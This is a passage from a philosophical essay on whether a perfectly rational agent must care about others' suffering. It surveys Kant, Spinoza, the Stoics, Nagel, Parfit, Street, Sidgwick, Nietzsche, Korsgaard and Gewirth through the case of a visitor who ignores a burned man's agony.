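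Vilhauer goes further than Denis. Kant thought that people have a duty to adopt one another's permissible ends, such as being free of pain. Vilhauer argues that this requires sympathy, because without it a person can only promote someone else's end for some purpose of their own. If he is right, practical reason requires people to feel for others as well as help them. On any of these readings, Kant opposes distress that does no good or that overwhelms judgement, and he wants people to be free of it partly so that they can help others.

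### Spinoza against pity

In the *Ethics*, published after his death in 1677, Baruch Spinoza tried to prove his moral philosophy in numbered propositions, as in a geometry textbook. In one of them he argued that pity, in a person who lives by reason, is in itself "bad and useless". He thought it was bad because it is a kind of pain, and all pain is bad in itself because it reduces a person's power to act. He thought it was useless because reason alone would lead us to try to free someone from misery, which is the good that comes of pity.

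The second half of this proof contradicts the requirement claim. Pity is useless only if reason also leads people to relieve misery, since otherwise pity would do something that reason couldn't. Spinoza also makes the practical objection that people who are easily moved by tears often do things they regret, partly because some tears are false. But he says expressly that he is speaking only of people who live by reason. He says that anyone whom neither reason nor compassion moves to help others is rightly called inhuman, and the visitor fits that description exactly. He later compares compassion to the pain in an injured part of the body, which is a good sign because it shows that the flesh hasn't died.

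It is less clear that Spinoza's rational person has concern in the sense used here. Spinoza starts from self-preservation, which he calls the only foundation of virtue. He argues that nothing is more useful to a human being than other human beings who live by reason. The highest good, in his view, is understanding, which everyone can have without leaving less for others. He concludes that people who live by reason will want for others the good they want for themselves.

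On one reading, this makes other people's welfare a means. The rational visitor would fetch the morphine because a man in agony can't think, and people who can think are useful to others. A more generous reading is that Spinoza saw no real separation between one person's good and another's, since both consist in the same understanding. On either reading, his reason for helping isn't that someone is suffering. He grants that animals feel, but still says that people may use them as they please because their nature is unlike ours. By the same reasoning, a rational being with a nature entirely unlike ours might have no reason to help the burned man, though Spinoza doesn't argue that helping would be wrong.

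Spinoza's rational person, too, has emotions and desires as well as logic. Spinoza held that knowledge of good and evil can't restrain an emotion merely by being true, but only by being an emotion itself, a view close to Hume's. He also thought that reason has desires of its own, which can never be excessive.

### The Stoics on pain

Kant and Spinoza both object to pity because it adds to the world's pain, so neither can consistently say that pain doesn't matter. The Stoics could, since they thought that only vice is bad. They called everything apart from virtue and vice, including pain, "indifferent".

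The Stoics used "indifferent" in two senses, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius distinguishes. In the weaker sense, a thing is indifferent if it makes no difference to whether a life is happy, even though people naturally seek or avoid it. In the stronger sense, it is indifferent if people neither seek nor avoid it, such as having an odd or even number of hairs on one's head. The Stoics thought pain was indifferent only in the weaker sense. They called it "dispreferred", so a Stoic visitor could still fetch morphine for someone in pain.

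The Stoics also aimed at freedom from passion, but they defined a passion as an impulse that involves a mistaken judgement of value. They counted pity as a passion because it is distress at a supposed evil that has befallen someone else. They allowed the wise person some feelings that involve no such mistake, including goodwill, which means wishing someone well for that person's own sake.

Epictetus, in *The Handbook*, applies the theory to a man weeping because his son has gone abroad or he has lost his property. He says the man is hurt by his view of the event, not by the event itself, since it might not hurt someone else. Epictetus advises going along with him in conversation and even groaning with him if necessary, but taking care "not to groan inwardly too". The notes in Dickinson College Commentaries describe this as advice not to be carried away by impressions when sympathising with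 apparent misfortunes. The advice sounds chilly, and a friend who found out might feel deceived, but it concerns the comforter's own state of mind and doesn't tell him to stop wanting the mourner to feel better.

The example also suits the theory better than the burned man would, because some fathers are content when their sons go abroad, while burns like his would hurt anyone. A Stoic would have to distinguish the man's sensation from his judgement that it is an evil, and say that only the judgement is up to him.

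Still, this theory has the right form to support the requirement claim, because it accuses a feeling of resting on a falsehood. Extended from distress to concern, the argument would be:

1. Anyone who wants the man's pain to stop, for its own sake, judges that his pain is bad.
2. Nothing is bad except vice.
3. So anyone who has this concern is making a false judgement.

The Stoics' own account of preference casts doubt on the first premise. Their wise person prefers health to pain without judging that health is good, so it seems he could prefer the burned man's relief in the same way. Cicero reports their comparison with an archer, who does everything he can to hit the target but doesn't treat hitting it as his ultimate good. This kind of preference may be weaker than what most people mean by caring, but someone who prefers the man's relief to his agony, and not as a means to anything else,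 isn't indifferent to his suffering.

The second premise is a substantial claim about value that doesn't follow from logic alone. The Stoics argued that whatever is good must always benefit, and that health isn't good because people can use it badly. By the same standard, pain isn't bad, because people can sometimes use it well. But this shows only that pain can have good effects. Spinoza accepted that pain may be good insofar as it restrains a harmful pleasure, but still held that it is bad in itself.

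Aristo of Chios, an early Stoic and a pupil of the school's founder, held something like the requirement claim. He rejected the distinction between preferred and dispreferred things, and taught that the goal of life is complete indifference to everything except virtue and vice. On his view, the visitor would be mistaken to prefer, in itself, that the man be free of pain. She would be equally mistaken to prefer finishing her chapter, or to mind if her own hand were on fire. In Cicero's dialogue *On Ends*, the Stoic spokesman objects that wisdom would have no function if there were no reason to choose one such thing over another.

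## Does suffering give every rational agent a reason to relieve it?

Few people could agree with Aristo while holding a hand over a flame. Whatever their philosophy, most would say that the burning gives them a reason to pull the hand away. Objectivists about reasons build on this thought, holding that facts about a thing, such as what agony is like, can give people reasons to want or avoid it, whatever they already want. Subjectivists hold that all of a person's reasons ultimately come from their own desires, likes and dislikes. If the objectivists are right, the burned man's pain might give the visitor a reason to fetch the morphine even though she doesn't care about him.

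### The next bed

In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) imagined several people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One of them understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel thought that only someone in the grip of philosophy could ask this, because it is so obvious that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as his own.

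Pain might not be bad at all, it might be bad only for the person who has it, or it might simply be bad. If it weren't bad at all, an observer couldn't even say that someone has a reason not to touch a hot stove. Nagel thought this was the least plausible view and focused mostly on the other two. An agent-relative reason can't be stated in general form without referring to the person who has it, as in "everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain". An agent-neutral reason can, as in "everyone has a reason to want any pain to stop". If pain gives only agent-relative reasons, one person's pain gives a stranger no reason to want it to end.

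Nagel found the agent-relative view peculiar because a woman with a headache would have to believe that she has a reason to take an aspirin but that, from the outside, there is no reason for her to have one. He also contrasted pain with personal projects. If someone badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, strangers have no reason to want him at the summit, since the climb matters only because he has made it his goal. People want pain to stop as soon as they feel it, without having to adopt relief as a goal, and Nagel thought the idea of oneself plays no part in that reaction. So an observer who shares the sufferer's attitude will think, "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

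Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objected that even if everyone's pain is equally awful, Nagel can't conclude that everyone has a reason to relieve it. Two people can have equally crushing debts, though each has a reason to pay only their own. Nagel could answer that a debt always belongs to somebody, while the badness of pain doesn't seem to depend on whose pain it is. But the truth of a thought can depend on something the thinker leaves out of it. A woman who looks out of the window and thinks "it's raining" needn't think about where she is, yet her thought is true only of that place. Someone who thinks "this is awful" may likewise be noticing something that is awful only for her, without thinking about herself.

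Nagel put the step differently in *Mind and Cosmos*, saying that a person can see that causing another creature to suffer counts against an action by generalising from the evident badness of her own suffering. But she could conclude either that every creature's suffering gives *that creature* a reason to avoid it, or that it gives *everyone* a reason to prevent it. Both conclusions treat all creatures alike, but only the second implies that other people have a reason to help the burned man. Korsgaard rejects the choice between agent-relative and agent-neutral value, and holds that values arise from relations between people. On her view, the man's pain could give the visitor a reason, but only through some relation between the two.

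Nagel allowed that someone could believe without contradiction that pain is bad only for the sufferer, or not bad at all, and he didn't claim to have a proof. But he argued that people who deny that pain is simply bad need to explain why, since everyone with a burn wants to be rid of the pain without being taught to. That is a fair answer to someone who demands a logical proof, but a weaker one to someone who finds it just as natural to think that each person's pain is their own business.

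### Agony on Thursday

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), began with a case that involves only one person. Suppose that on Monday a nurse tells the burned man that changing his dressings on Thursday will be agonising unless he signs a form today for an anaesthetic. He knows exactly what it will be like. He has thought it over as well as anyone could, and he still has no desire to avoid Thursday's agony. Nothing else he wants depends on it either. Parfit's "agony argument" then runs:

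1. The man has a reason now to want to avoid the agony on Thursday.
2. On subjective theories, his reasons depend only on desires he has now, or would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. He has no such desire that signing the form would satisfy.
4. So subjective theories imply that he has no reason to sign.
5. So subjective theories are false.

The agony has to lie in the future because of what Parfit thought agony was. He thought that the state of having a sensation one intensely dislikes is bad, but that no sensation is bad in itself. Someone in that state wants it to stop, so a subjectivist can easily explain why he has a reason to stop it. But nobody can dislike on Monday a sensation he won't have until Thursday, so on Monday the man can only want, or fail to want, not to have it.

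David Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, agrees that the man has a reason to sign, and argues that subjectivists can say so. He proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle, under which a person who will have a reason to get something later has a reason now to make getting it possible. On Thursday the man will hate what he feels and will have a reason to be free of it. He therefore has a reason on Monday to sign the form, and that reason still comes from his own attitudes.

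Parfit thought that a subjectivist couldn't adopt such a principle, because it is a rule about what people should want. Sobel answers that subjectivists have always accepted some formal rules about wants, such as the ban on circular preferences. His principle is formal too. It doesn't apply to a person until he cares about something for no further reason, and then it requires him to serve what he will care about over his whole life. If Parfit won't call this view subjectivism, Sobel would give up the name. All reasons would still come from what people happen to favour, and Parfit's argument wouldn't show otherwise.

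If future desires count, perhaps past ones do too. Then a man of fifty would have a reason to drive a fire engine because at five he wanted to drive one at fifty. Sobel replies that his principle only passes on reasons and is not an account of where they come from. If ultimate reasons come only from wanting a thing at the time one gets it, a man who no longer wants to drive a fire engine at fifty has no reason to, so there was never a reason to pass on. Sobel admits that people who expect their values to get worse are a harder case. Someone who knows he will become vicious may one day strongly want to torture people, and it is unclear whether he has any reason now to prepare to satisfy that desire.

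Parfit also complained that subjective theories are "built on sand", because they trace every reason back to desires that nobody has a reason to have. Sobel points out that Parfit says the same about likings. Parfit holds that nobody has a reason to dislike the feeling of a burn, yet disliking it gives people reasons. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, starts his positive argument from such cases. For example, Lila has a reason to choose Lagavulin because it's her favourite whisky. If liking can create reasons there, both subjectivists and their opponents need to explain why it couldn't do so everywhere.

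Sobel seems to have defended subjectivism successfully against the agony argument, but his defence doesn't show that other people must have a reason to help someone who depends on them. Nagel once suggested that any ground for counting one's own future reasons would also be a ground for counting other people's. Sobel disagrees, because the man on Monday and the man on Thursday are the same agent, and the visitor is not. On his view, the man's future agony gives the man a reason to sign the form, but it gives the visitor a reason only if it affects something she cares about now or will care about later.

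### Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave an earlier example of someone who seems irrational about his own pain. The man cares in the ordinary way about his pleasures and pains, except for those on future Tuesdays. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday arrives he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs. He knows that he will be the one suffering and that Tuesday is only a name people give to certain days.

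His preferences can be consistent, since he ranks future pains by a rule that takes into account whether they fall on a Tuesday. Parfit held that he is still irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind an ordeal less. If Parfit is right, an agent can know all the facts, choose the right means to consistent ends, and still be irrational because of what he wants. Hume would have to disagree, because the man makes neither of the two mistakes that Hume recognised.

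Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays seems irrational only until we imagine him in detail. Suppose his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. Now suppose instead that he has the same attitude on Tuesdays as on other days. Street called this version Indy. Every Tuesday he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals, so he sensibly books all his painful appointments for that day. He is peculiar, but he doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

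Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays, but just prefers to have painful sensations when they won't make him suffer. In a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. Chappell therefore proposes a test in which Indy chooses between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would cause the Tuesday suffering after convincing him that it was Wednesday, so that he experienced it fully instead of becoming detached. Choosing the moderate suffering would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, while if he chose the intense suffering, he would no longer look reasonable.

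Chappell seems right that Street changed the example. But when he calls the remaining character irrational, he is relying on intuition, and Street could say that people have this intuition because the character is so unlike them. Michael Smith tried to explain the fault as a lack of coherence. He argued that someone who minds agony on only six days out of seven draws an arbitrary line, so his desires are less unified than those of someone who minds it on all seven. Parfit answered that a line is arbitrary only when there is no reason to draw it there, so Smith was already assuming facts about what gives people reasons.

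Sobel's principle also counts against the man who minds agony once Tuesday comes, because he neglects attitudes he will have himself. The visitor neglects no attitude of her own, though she does distinguish between her pain and the burned man's. For Parfit's example to count against her, "it's his pain" would have to be as poor a reason for caring less as "it's on a Tuesday". The example can't show that, because in it the same person chooses and suffers.

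### A perfectly coherent torturer

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent" version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and would still want to if he were fully informed and reflected flawlessly. Kantians deny that such an agent is possible. Objectivists can accept that he is possible but say that his victims' agony gives him a reason to stop, which he fails to see. Street accepts that he is possible but says that he has no such reason and has every reason to torture.

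Many people take that as a refutation of her view. Street replies that they are picturing the historical Caligula, who surely had other wishes and was confused about many things. An agent with only this one aim and no confusion about it would be more like a dangerous visitor from another planet. Everyone else would have excellent reasons to lock him up and could also call him vicious, just as Hume could condemn a preference without finding a mistake in it. Street gives up only the claim that he has reasoned badly, and it isn't obvious that this claim would comfort his victims much.

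Street also argues that objectivists are like people who feel sure they have won a lottery. There are countless coherent sets of values, and an agent with any of them might find its own evident. If the truth about value is independent of them all, it would take great luck for ours to match it. An objectivist can reply that this assumes every set of values is equally likely to be correct. Someone who finds it incredible that torture is worth pursuing for its own sake will reject that assumption. This reply relies on the judgements that Street questions. But nobody can estimate how likely a set of values is to be correct without relying on some judgement about value, so Street can't simply assume equal odds either.

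### The point of view of the universe

Parfit held that suffering is bad for the person who suffers, who therefore has a reason to avoid it. He held that it is also bad impersonally, meaning that everyone has a reason to want it not to happen and to prevent it if they can. He took this second claim to be a truth that people can recognise by thinking clearly about it, and didn't derive it from the agony argument, which concerns only a person's own future.

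In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed four conditions an ethical claim must meet to deserve that kind of trust. It must be clear and precise, still seem self-evident after careful reflection, not conflict with other such claims, and not be rejected by other competent judges. He thought most everyday moral rules failed these conditions. Among the principles he thought met them was that no individual's good matters more than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

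Sidgwick added that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just part of it. From these claims he derived an axiom of benevolence: each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where the other's good is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about. The axiom doesn't mention pain, so it needs the further premise that relief from agony is part of the burned man's good. Given that premise, the visitor should weigh his relief against her chapter as if both were hers, and the relief morphine would bring him easily outweighs the chapter.

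Sidgwick saw that an egoist could avoid his argument for universal benevolence by saying only that she ought to pursue her own good, without claiming that it matters more to the universe. He thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", so he couldn't prove her wrong. He ended with two principles that both seemed rational, universal benevolence and self-interest, and no way to reconcile them when they conflict. He called this the dualism of practical reason.

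Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended the axiom in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) and tried to break the tie. In their view, an intuition deserves trust if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree with it, and we can't plausibly explain it as the product of evolution or another process unrelated to truth. The belief that one should put oneself first fails the last condition, since creatures that looked after themselves left more descendants. The belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own child's seems to pass, because acting on it would have greatly reduced our ancestors' chances of leaving descendants.

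### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used evolution to argue against objective values of every kind. She was responding to realists, who hold that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. She argued that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would soon have died. People nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return kindness, and even chimpanzees seem drawn to help those who have groomed them. Selection probably worked on such basic tendencies long before anyone could put a judgement into words.

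The realist has to say how natural selection's influence on our values is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, selection shaped people's values without regard to the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if those values had turned out to be correct. If the realist says instead that our ancestors survived and reproduced because they could detect those truths, this is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it is a poor one. A simpler hypothesis is that ancestors who felt drawn to care for their children had more surviving children. That explanation works whether or not the children's survival is objectively good.

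De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that people can grasp moral truths as a by-product of their ability to reason. Natural selection favoured this ability because it helped people find food and deal with one another. But people can also use it to do advanced mathematics, which never helped their ancestors on the savannah, and to see that a stranger's good matters as much as their own.

Street had already considered a reply of this kind. She argued that a capacity to grasp truths about value would have to be highly specialised, and that specialised capacities, like the human eye, don't arise by accident. The comparison is unfair to philosophers who think that one general power of reasoning handles both ethics and arithmetic, but they still have to show that reasoning leads people to benevolence. People who praise impartiality may also make attractive allies, so evolution may have contributed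 to the belief. *Reason monolithism*, a 2023 paper in the journal *Theoria*, argues that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's form of realism avoids Street's dilemma, since it doesn't need human attitudes to have tracked the truth, but is vulnerable to a different version of it.

Guy Kahane raises a more awkward problem in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). The axiom of benevolence specifies whose good counts, but not what that good consists of. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore also need the conviction that suffering is bad, which evolution can explain at least as easily as it explains selfishness. If such explanations discredit a belief, the visitor has a duty to promote everyone's good but no grounds for thinking that relief from agony is part of it. If the belief that suffering is bad can be justified despite its evolutionary explanation, perhaps egoism can be too.

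The natural reply is that people know pain is bad because they feel it, and don't need to trust an inherited hunch. Street answers that this depends on what pain is. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feeling it unreflectively reacts against it as something to get rid of, then its badness depends partly on the creature's own attitude, and realism as she defines it is false. If a sensation can be pain without that reaction, then a patient on some miracle drug might enjoy his "pain" as other people enjoy a massage, and it is hard to believe that he would still have a reason to stop it. Some real patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it.

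Parfit can accept much of this. He already held that a sensation is bad to have only if the person dislikes it. He denied that the badness also depends on what people judge or want, and Street's argument about pain doesn't show that it does. But his answer brings him close to Sobel's view that the man's agony is bad because the man hates it. The man may well learn from feeling a burn that it is bad for him, but it is harder to see how he could learn from the feeling that it is bad from the point of view of the universe.

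### Nietzsche

Under Sidgwick's condition that competent judges agree, a serious dissenter could undermine the claim that suffering is bad. Parfit accepted a similar condition. He thought that if people who knew all the relevant facts and were thinking clearly still disagreed about whether suffering is bad, he would have to doubt that he had recognised a truth. He therefore devoted a chapter of *On What Matters* to Friedrich Nietzsche, who seemed to disagree.

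In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche ridiculed the wish to abolish suffering and credited "the discipline of suffering, of great suffering" with everything that had raised humanity. In a notebook from the following year, he wished suffering, sickness and humiliation on the people he cared about, because nothing else could prove what they were worth.

Parfit argued that many such remarks are about the effects of suffering. People who think that suffering is bad in itself can agree that it sometimes makes someone wiser or stronger. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche said that humanity's curse was the meaninglessness of suffering, not suffering itself, which fits this reading fairly well. Where Nietzsche clearly went further, Parfit thought something had distorted his judgement. Nietzsche was ill and in pain for much of his life and badly wanted to find it worthwhile.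 Parfit also thought that Nietzsche often meant something different when he wrote about values, since he tended to assume that an "ought" needs someone to command it.

Andrew Huddleston, in *Nietzsche and the Hope of Normative Convergence* (2017), thinks Parfit understates how deeply Nietzsche disagrees with him. On his reading, Nietzsche held that suffering can be part of what makes an achievement great, and not merely something people must endure to reach it. Parfit could reply that a good whole may have a part that is bad in itself. Andrew Hookom, in *But What Kind of Badness?*, allows that pain as such may be bad but denies that every particular pain is. He discusses grief. Many widows would refuse a pill that stopped them grieving, and they don't seem confused.

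This has little bearing on the burned man, whose agony isn't a mark of love and isn't helping him compose a symphony. Nietzsche's views are therefore weak evidence that such pain isn't bad. They are stronger evidence against the axiom of benevolence, because he despised pity and thought that some people mattered far more than others. He could have accepted that the agony is bad for the man and still denied that it was any concern of his own. And if, as Parfit suggests, years of pain could have biased Nietzsche towards finding suffering valuable, fear of pain could bias everyone else towards finding its badness obvious.

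### A reason that doesn't move her

Even if the objectivists are right about all of this, the visitor might still turn the page. Nagel held that whoever accepts that someone's pain is simply bad is committed to wanting it to stop. But people don't always live up to their commitments, and the visitor may never accept the claim. Parfit separated reasons from motives more sharply, and accused both Humeans and Kantians of confusing the force of a reason with the force of a motive. So he wouldn't take her lack of response as proof that she has no reason to relieve suffering. Williams would conclude that she has none if no sound deliberation could move her. But nothing in Parfit's position guarantees that an agent who has a reason to relieve suffering will do so.

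Objectivists also disagree about whether the unmoved visitor is irrational. Parfit was willing to call people irrational when they fail to respond to clear and very strong reasons. Scanlon keeps the word for people who fail to do what they judge they have reason to do, and the visitor makes no such judgement. He would say that she fails to see a reason to help. Whether that is an error of *reasoning* depends on whether practical reason includes the ability to recognise reasons, or only the ability to act consistently on reasons the agent already accepts.

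The permission claim is therefore false if all of the following are true:

- Some facts give people reasons that don't depend on their own attitudes.
- The fact that someone is in agony gives everyone else a reason of this kind to want it to stop.
- An agent who doesn't respond to such a reason has failed by the standards of reason itself.

Street rejects all reasons of this kind, and Sobel explains a person's reason to avoid his own agony without them. Carlson, like Sidgwick's egoist, disputes the step from one person's agony to a reason for everyone to relieve it. Someone who uses "irrational" as Scanlon does can accept both these reasons and that step, and still say that the visitor is wrong about what matters but not irrational.

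If only the sufferer has a reason to relieve the suffering, the permission claim survives, though it would oddly be irrational for the visitor to neglect her own burns but perfectly rational to neglect the sufferer's. If everyone has a reason, she is failing to respond to a reason to want his pain to stop. She has hardly anything to weigh against that reason, since she would lose nothing by giving the injection. If her failure is a failure of reason, a perfectly rational agent can't be indifferent to human suffering, and both the permission claim and the requirement claim are false.

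Most of the dispute comes down to whether one person's agony gives other people a reason to relieve it. Nagel, Parfit and Sidgwick asked their readers to think carefully about what suffering is like and to see that it matters whoever has it. They didn't derive this from any less disputed claim. Most readers do see that it matters, but the visitor can truthfully say that she has thought about it and doesn't.

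## Do consistency or self-interest commit an agent to caring about others?

Some philosophers think the visitor is committed to caring about the burned man whether or not she sees that his agony matters. They start from claims she can hardly deny, such as that she acts for reasons and wants some things for herself. They argue that if she accepts these claims but gives no weight to other people, she contradicts herself or acts against her own interests.

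Even if such an argument succeeds, it may do little to help the man. It might establish only a duty of restraint (not making others worse off), which the visitor already meets by sitting still. Or it might establish a duty of respect, which means treating other people's claims as binding on her. Neither requires concern, because she could fetch the morphine out of respect for his rights and still be indifferent to his pain.

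### A maxim of never helping

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles, which he called maxims, that they could will everyone to follow. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he applied this test to a man whose life is going well and who sees others struggling. The man thinks, "What has it to do with me?" He won't take anything from them, but he won't help them either.

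Some maxims fail because we can't conceive of a world in which everyone followed them. If everyone who needed money made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe the promises, so nobody could borrow money that way. Kant thought we can conceive of a world in which nobody helps others. He thought the human race could survive in it, and would even do better than it does when people chatter about sympathy and then cheat each other. But he argued that a man who doesn't want to help others still can't *will* such a world, because he may one day need other people's love and sympathy, and he would have deprived himself of the help he wants.

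Kant's argument rests on a conflict between two things the visitor wills now, that people help her when she needs it and that nobody help anybody. It sounds like advice to help others so that they will help you, and Schopenhauer read it that way, but it doesn't depend on others returning her help. If she keeps reading tonight, that won't cause anyone to refuse her help next year.

Sidgwick, in a note to *The Methods of Ethics*, doubted that everyone wills to be helped when in need. We can imagine a man so independent that he would endure any hardship rather than accept aid. A strong man might also consider his chances in life and decide that he would gain more than he lost in a world where people didn't help each other. Kant remarked, in a footnote to the *Groundwork*, that many people would gladly go without help if this excused them from giving it. He meant this as an objection to the Golden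 Rule, but it seems to count against his own argument too.

Barbara Herman replied in 1984 that the strong man is calculating odds, and Kant's test isn't about odds. People have some ends they can't give up, above all remaining able to act, and no human being can be sure of achieving those ends alone. A proud man can refuse a loan, but if he falls unconscious he needs someone else to get him to hospital. This is a good answer to Sidgwick's strong man, and it applies to the visitor too, since she could have a stroke.

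But the answer relies on the fact that human beings need help. Suppose an agent could repair any damage to itself and knew that it would never need anyone. It could will a world without help and lose nothing it wanted. A Kantian might reply that it still *could have* needed help. But then willing that world would conflict only with what the agent would have willed in other circumstances, not with anything it wills now. Even if Kant was right that the moral law holds for every rational being, this argument doesn't give every rational being a duty to help.

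Kant had another argument, which doesn't depend on need. He held that every rational being is an end in itself, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means. He added that avoiding harm isn't enough, because if another person's being an end in itself is to have its full effect on me, I must also make that person's ends my own, as far as possible. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, explain that Kant's duties of love are primarily duties to have certain ends, and that nobody has a right to compel others to fulfill them. So the burned man couldn't have anyone force the visitor to help, but she would be wrong not to make his relief one of her own ends. Having that end is close to being concerned for him, whatever she feels.

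Sidgwick objected to this argument too. Kant holds that a human being is an end in itself *as rational*, but the ends that kindness serves mostly come from desires and aversions that have nothing to do with reason. It is hard to see why respecting someone's reason means adopting those ends. A Kantian could reply that agony stops the man from reasoning. But then the visitor would be helping in order to protect his reasoning, and a drug that cleared his head but left him in pain would do just as well.

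### Valuing one's own humanity

Kant also had to explain why the visitor should regard anyone else as an end in itself. He said that each rational being necessarily thinks of its own existence this way, and that everyone does so on the same rational ground. Christine Korsgaard tried to develop this thought into an argument in *The Sources of Normativity*.

Korsgaard starts from the fact that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a reason, and she thinks their reasons come from a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself. Being a psychiatrist, for instance, gives a woman a reason to keep her patients' secrets. The woman can stop being a psychiatrist, but she can't stop being the kind of creature that needs some practical identity to act. Korsgaard calls this her humanity, and argues that if the woman takes any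 of her reasons seriously, she must value the humanity they come from.

The visitor thinks her novel is worth finishing, though it matters only because it matters to her. On Korsgaard's view, she is therefore treating herself as someone who matters. One might doubt this, since a smoker can want a cigarette and wish she weren't the kind of person to whom cigarettes matter. Korsgaard could answer that the smoker must be judging her craving from another identity she values, perhaps as a mother or an athlete.

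Even if that is right, the visitor must value only her own humanity. Korsgaard admits that consistency alone won't take her any further. It can force her to grant that the man's desires give *him* reasons, just as hers give her reasons, but it can't force her to share his. Korsgaard adds that even if an argument from consistency worked, it would show that the visitor owed it to herself to treat the man well, when she should owe it to him.

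Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons are public, borrowing an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose someone uses "S" for a sensation that nobody else could ever understand, and her only test for using the word correctly is that she feels like saying it. She can't get it wrong, so she doesn't mean anything by it. Korsgaard thinks reasons resemble meanings because people can also fail to follow a reason. She concludes that if I can bind myself by a reason, I must be able to bind someone else in the same way.

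She supports this with ordinary experience. We can hardly hear words in our own language as mere noise. If someone calls your name, you can keep walking, but you have to ignore them, which takes some effort. Or suppose a stranger being tormented by another asks him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop. In Korsgaard's view, he must then accept that he is obliged to stop too. If the burned man called the visitor by name and asked for morphine, he would give her a reason. She might think that other reasons outweighed it, but she couldn't treat his request as mere noise.

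An egoist can say that this only shows how easily people give in to one another. A person can also understand a reason without being bound by it. A chess player knows why her opponent wants to capture her queen. His reason is public, since he could explain it to anyone who knew the game, but it gives her no reason to let him have the queen. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that others must be able to understand our reasons.

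In *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, Ben-Moshe notes that critics have repeatedly attacked Korsgaard's claim about public reasons. He defends a qualified version of her conclusion, but bases it on Adam Smith's theory of moral sentiments. This may explain why people value one another, but the argument then depends on sentiment, which the visitor may lack.

Pain is a difficulty for Korsgaard's theory, because animals suffer although they don't reflect on their reasons. She argues that pain is painful partly because of how it feels and partly because we are inclined to fight it, which is why lying down or taking a tranquilliser can help. She concludes that to be in pain is to perceive a reason to change one's condition. Since she thinks reasons are public, an animal's cry can give people a reason to help, much as a person's words can. If so, the burned man's groans would give the visitor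 a reason to help even if the man never spoke.

This would make suffering itself matter, not just the ability to reason. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard also argues that anyone who regards herself as an end in itself must regard her natural interests as valuable, and that other animals can be ends in themselves too. This partly answers Sidgwick, because the man's interest in being free of pain would count whether or not it was connected to his reason. But the visitor can accept that her own natural interests matter to her and still ask why his should matter to her.

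### From needing something to having a right to it

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to reach other people's claims through rights. He didn't begin by asserting that anyone has rights. He asked what every agent must accept, from her own point of view, if she isn't to contradict the fact that she is an agent. Based on the summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* and on Gewirth's own writing, the argument would go like this for the visitor:

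1. I act for purposes, and I regard those purposes as good.
2. I can't achieve purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. The ground of this claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. I must therefore grant the same right to every agent.

Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* makes clear that "good" in step 1 means good by any standard the agent uses, moral or not. She claims the right in step 3 for the sake of her own interests, so it becomes a moral right only at step 5, when she has to uphold other people's interests as well. The resulting rule, which Gewirth called the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own.

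Step 4 is stronger than it looks. Suppose the visitor says that she has the right because she is unusually clever, and that less clever people don't have it. She would have to admit that she would lose the right if she became less clever. But even then she would have purposes and need freedom and well-being as much as ever, so by step 3 she would still have to claim the right. Her claim therefore can't rest on her cleverness.

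Most of the dispute is about step 3. A boxer needs to stay conscious to win, so he wants his opponent to miss, but he doesn't think his opponent *ought* to miss. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that rights depend on rules a society has established, so claiming a right where no such rules exist would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money.

Gewirth replied that if the visitor denies that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she is saying that they may take them away, which contradicts her belief that she *must* have them. But the boxer accepts that his opponent is allowed to knock him out, and still tries to prevent it. He isn't contradicting himself, because "I must stay conscious" describes what his own aims require, not what his opponent is allowed to do.

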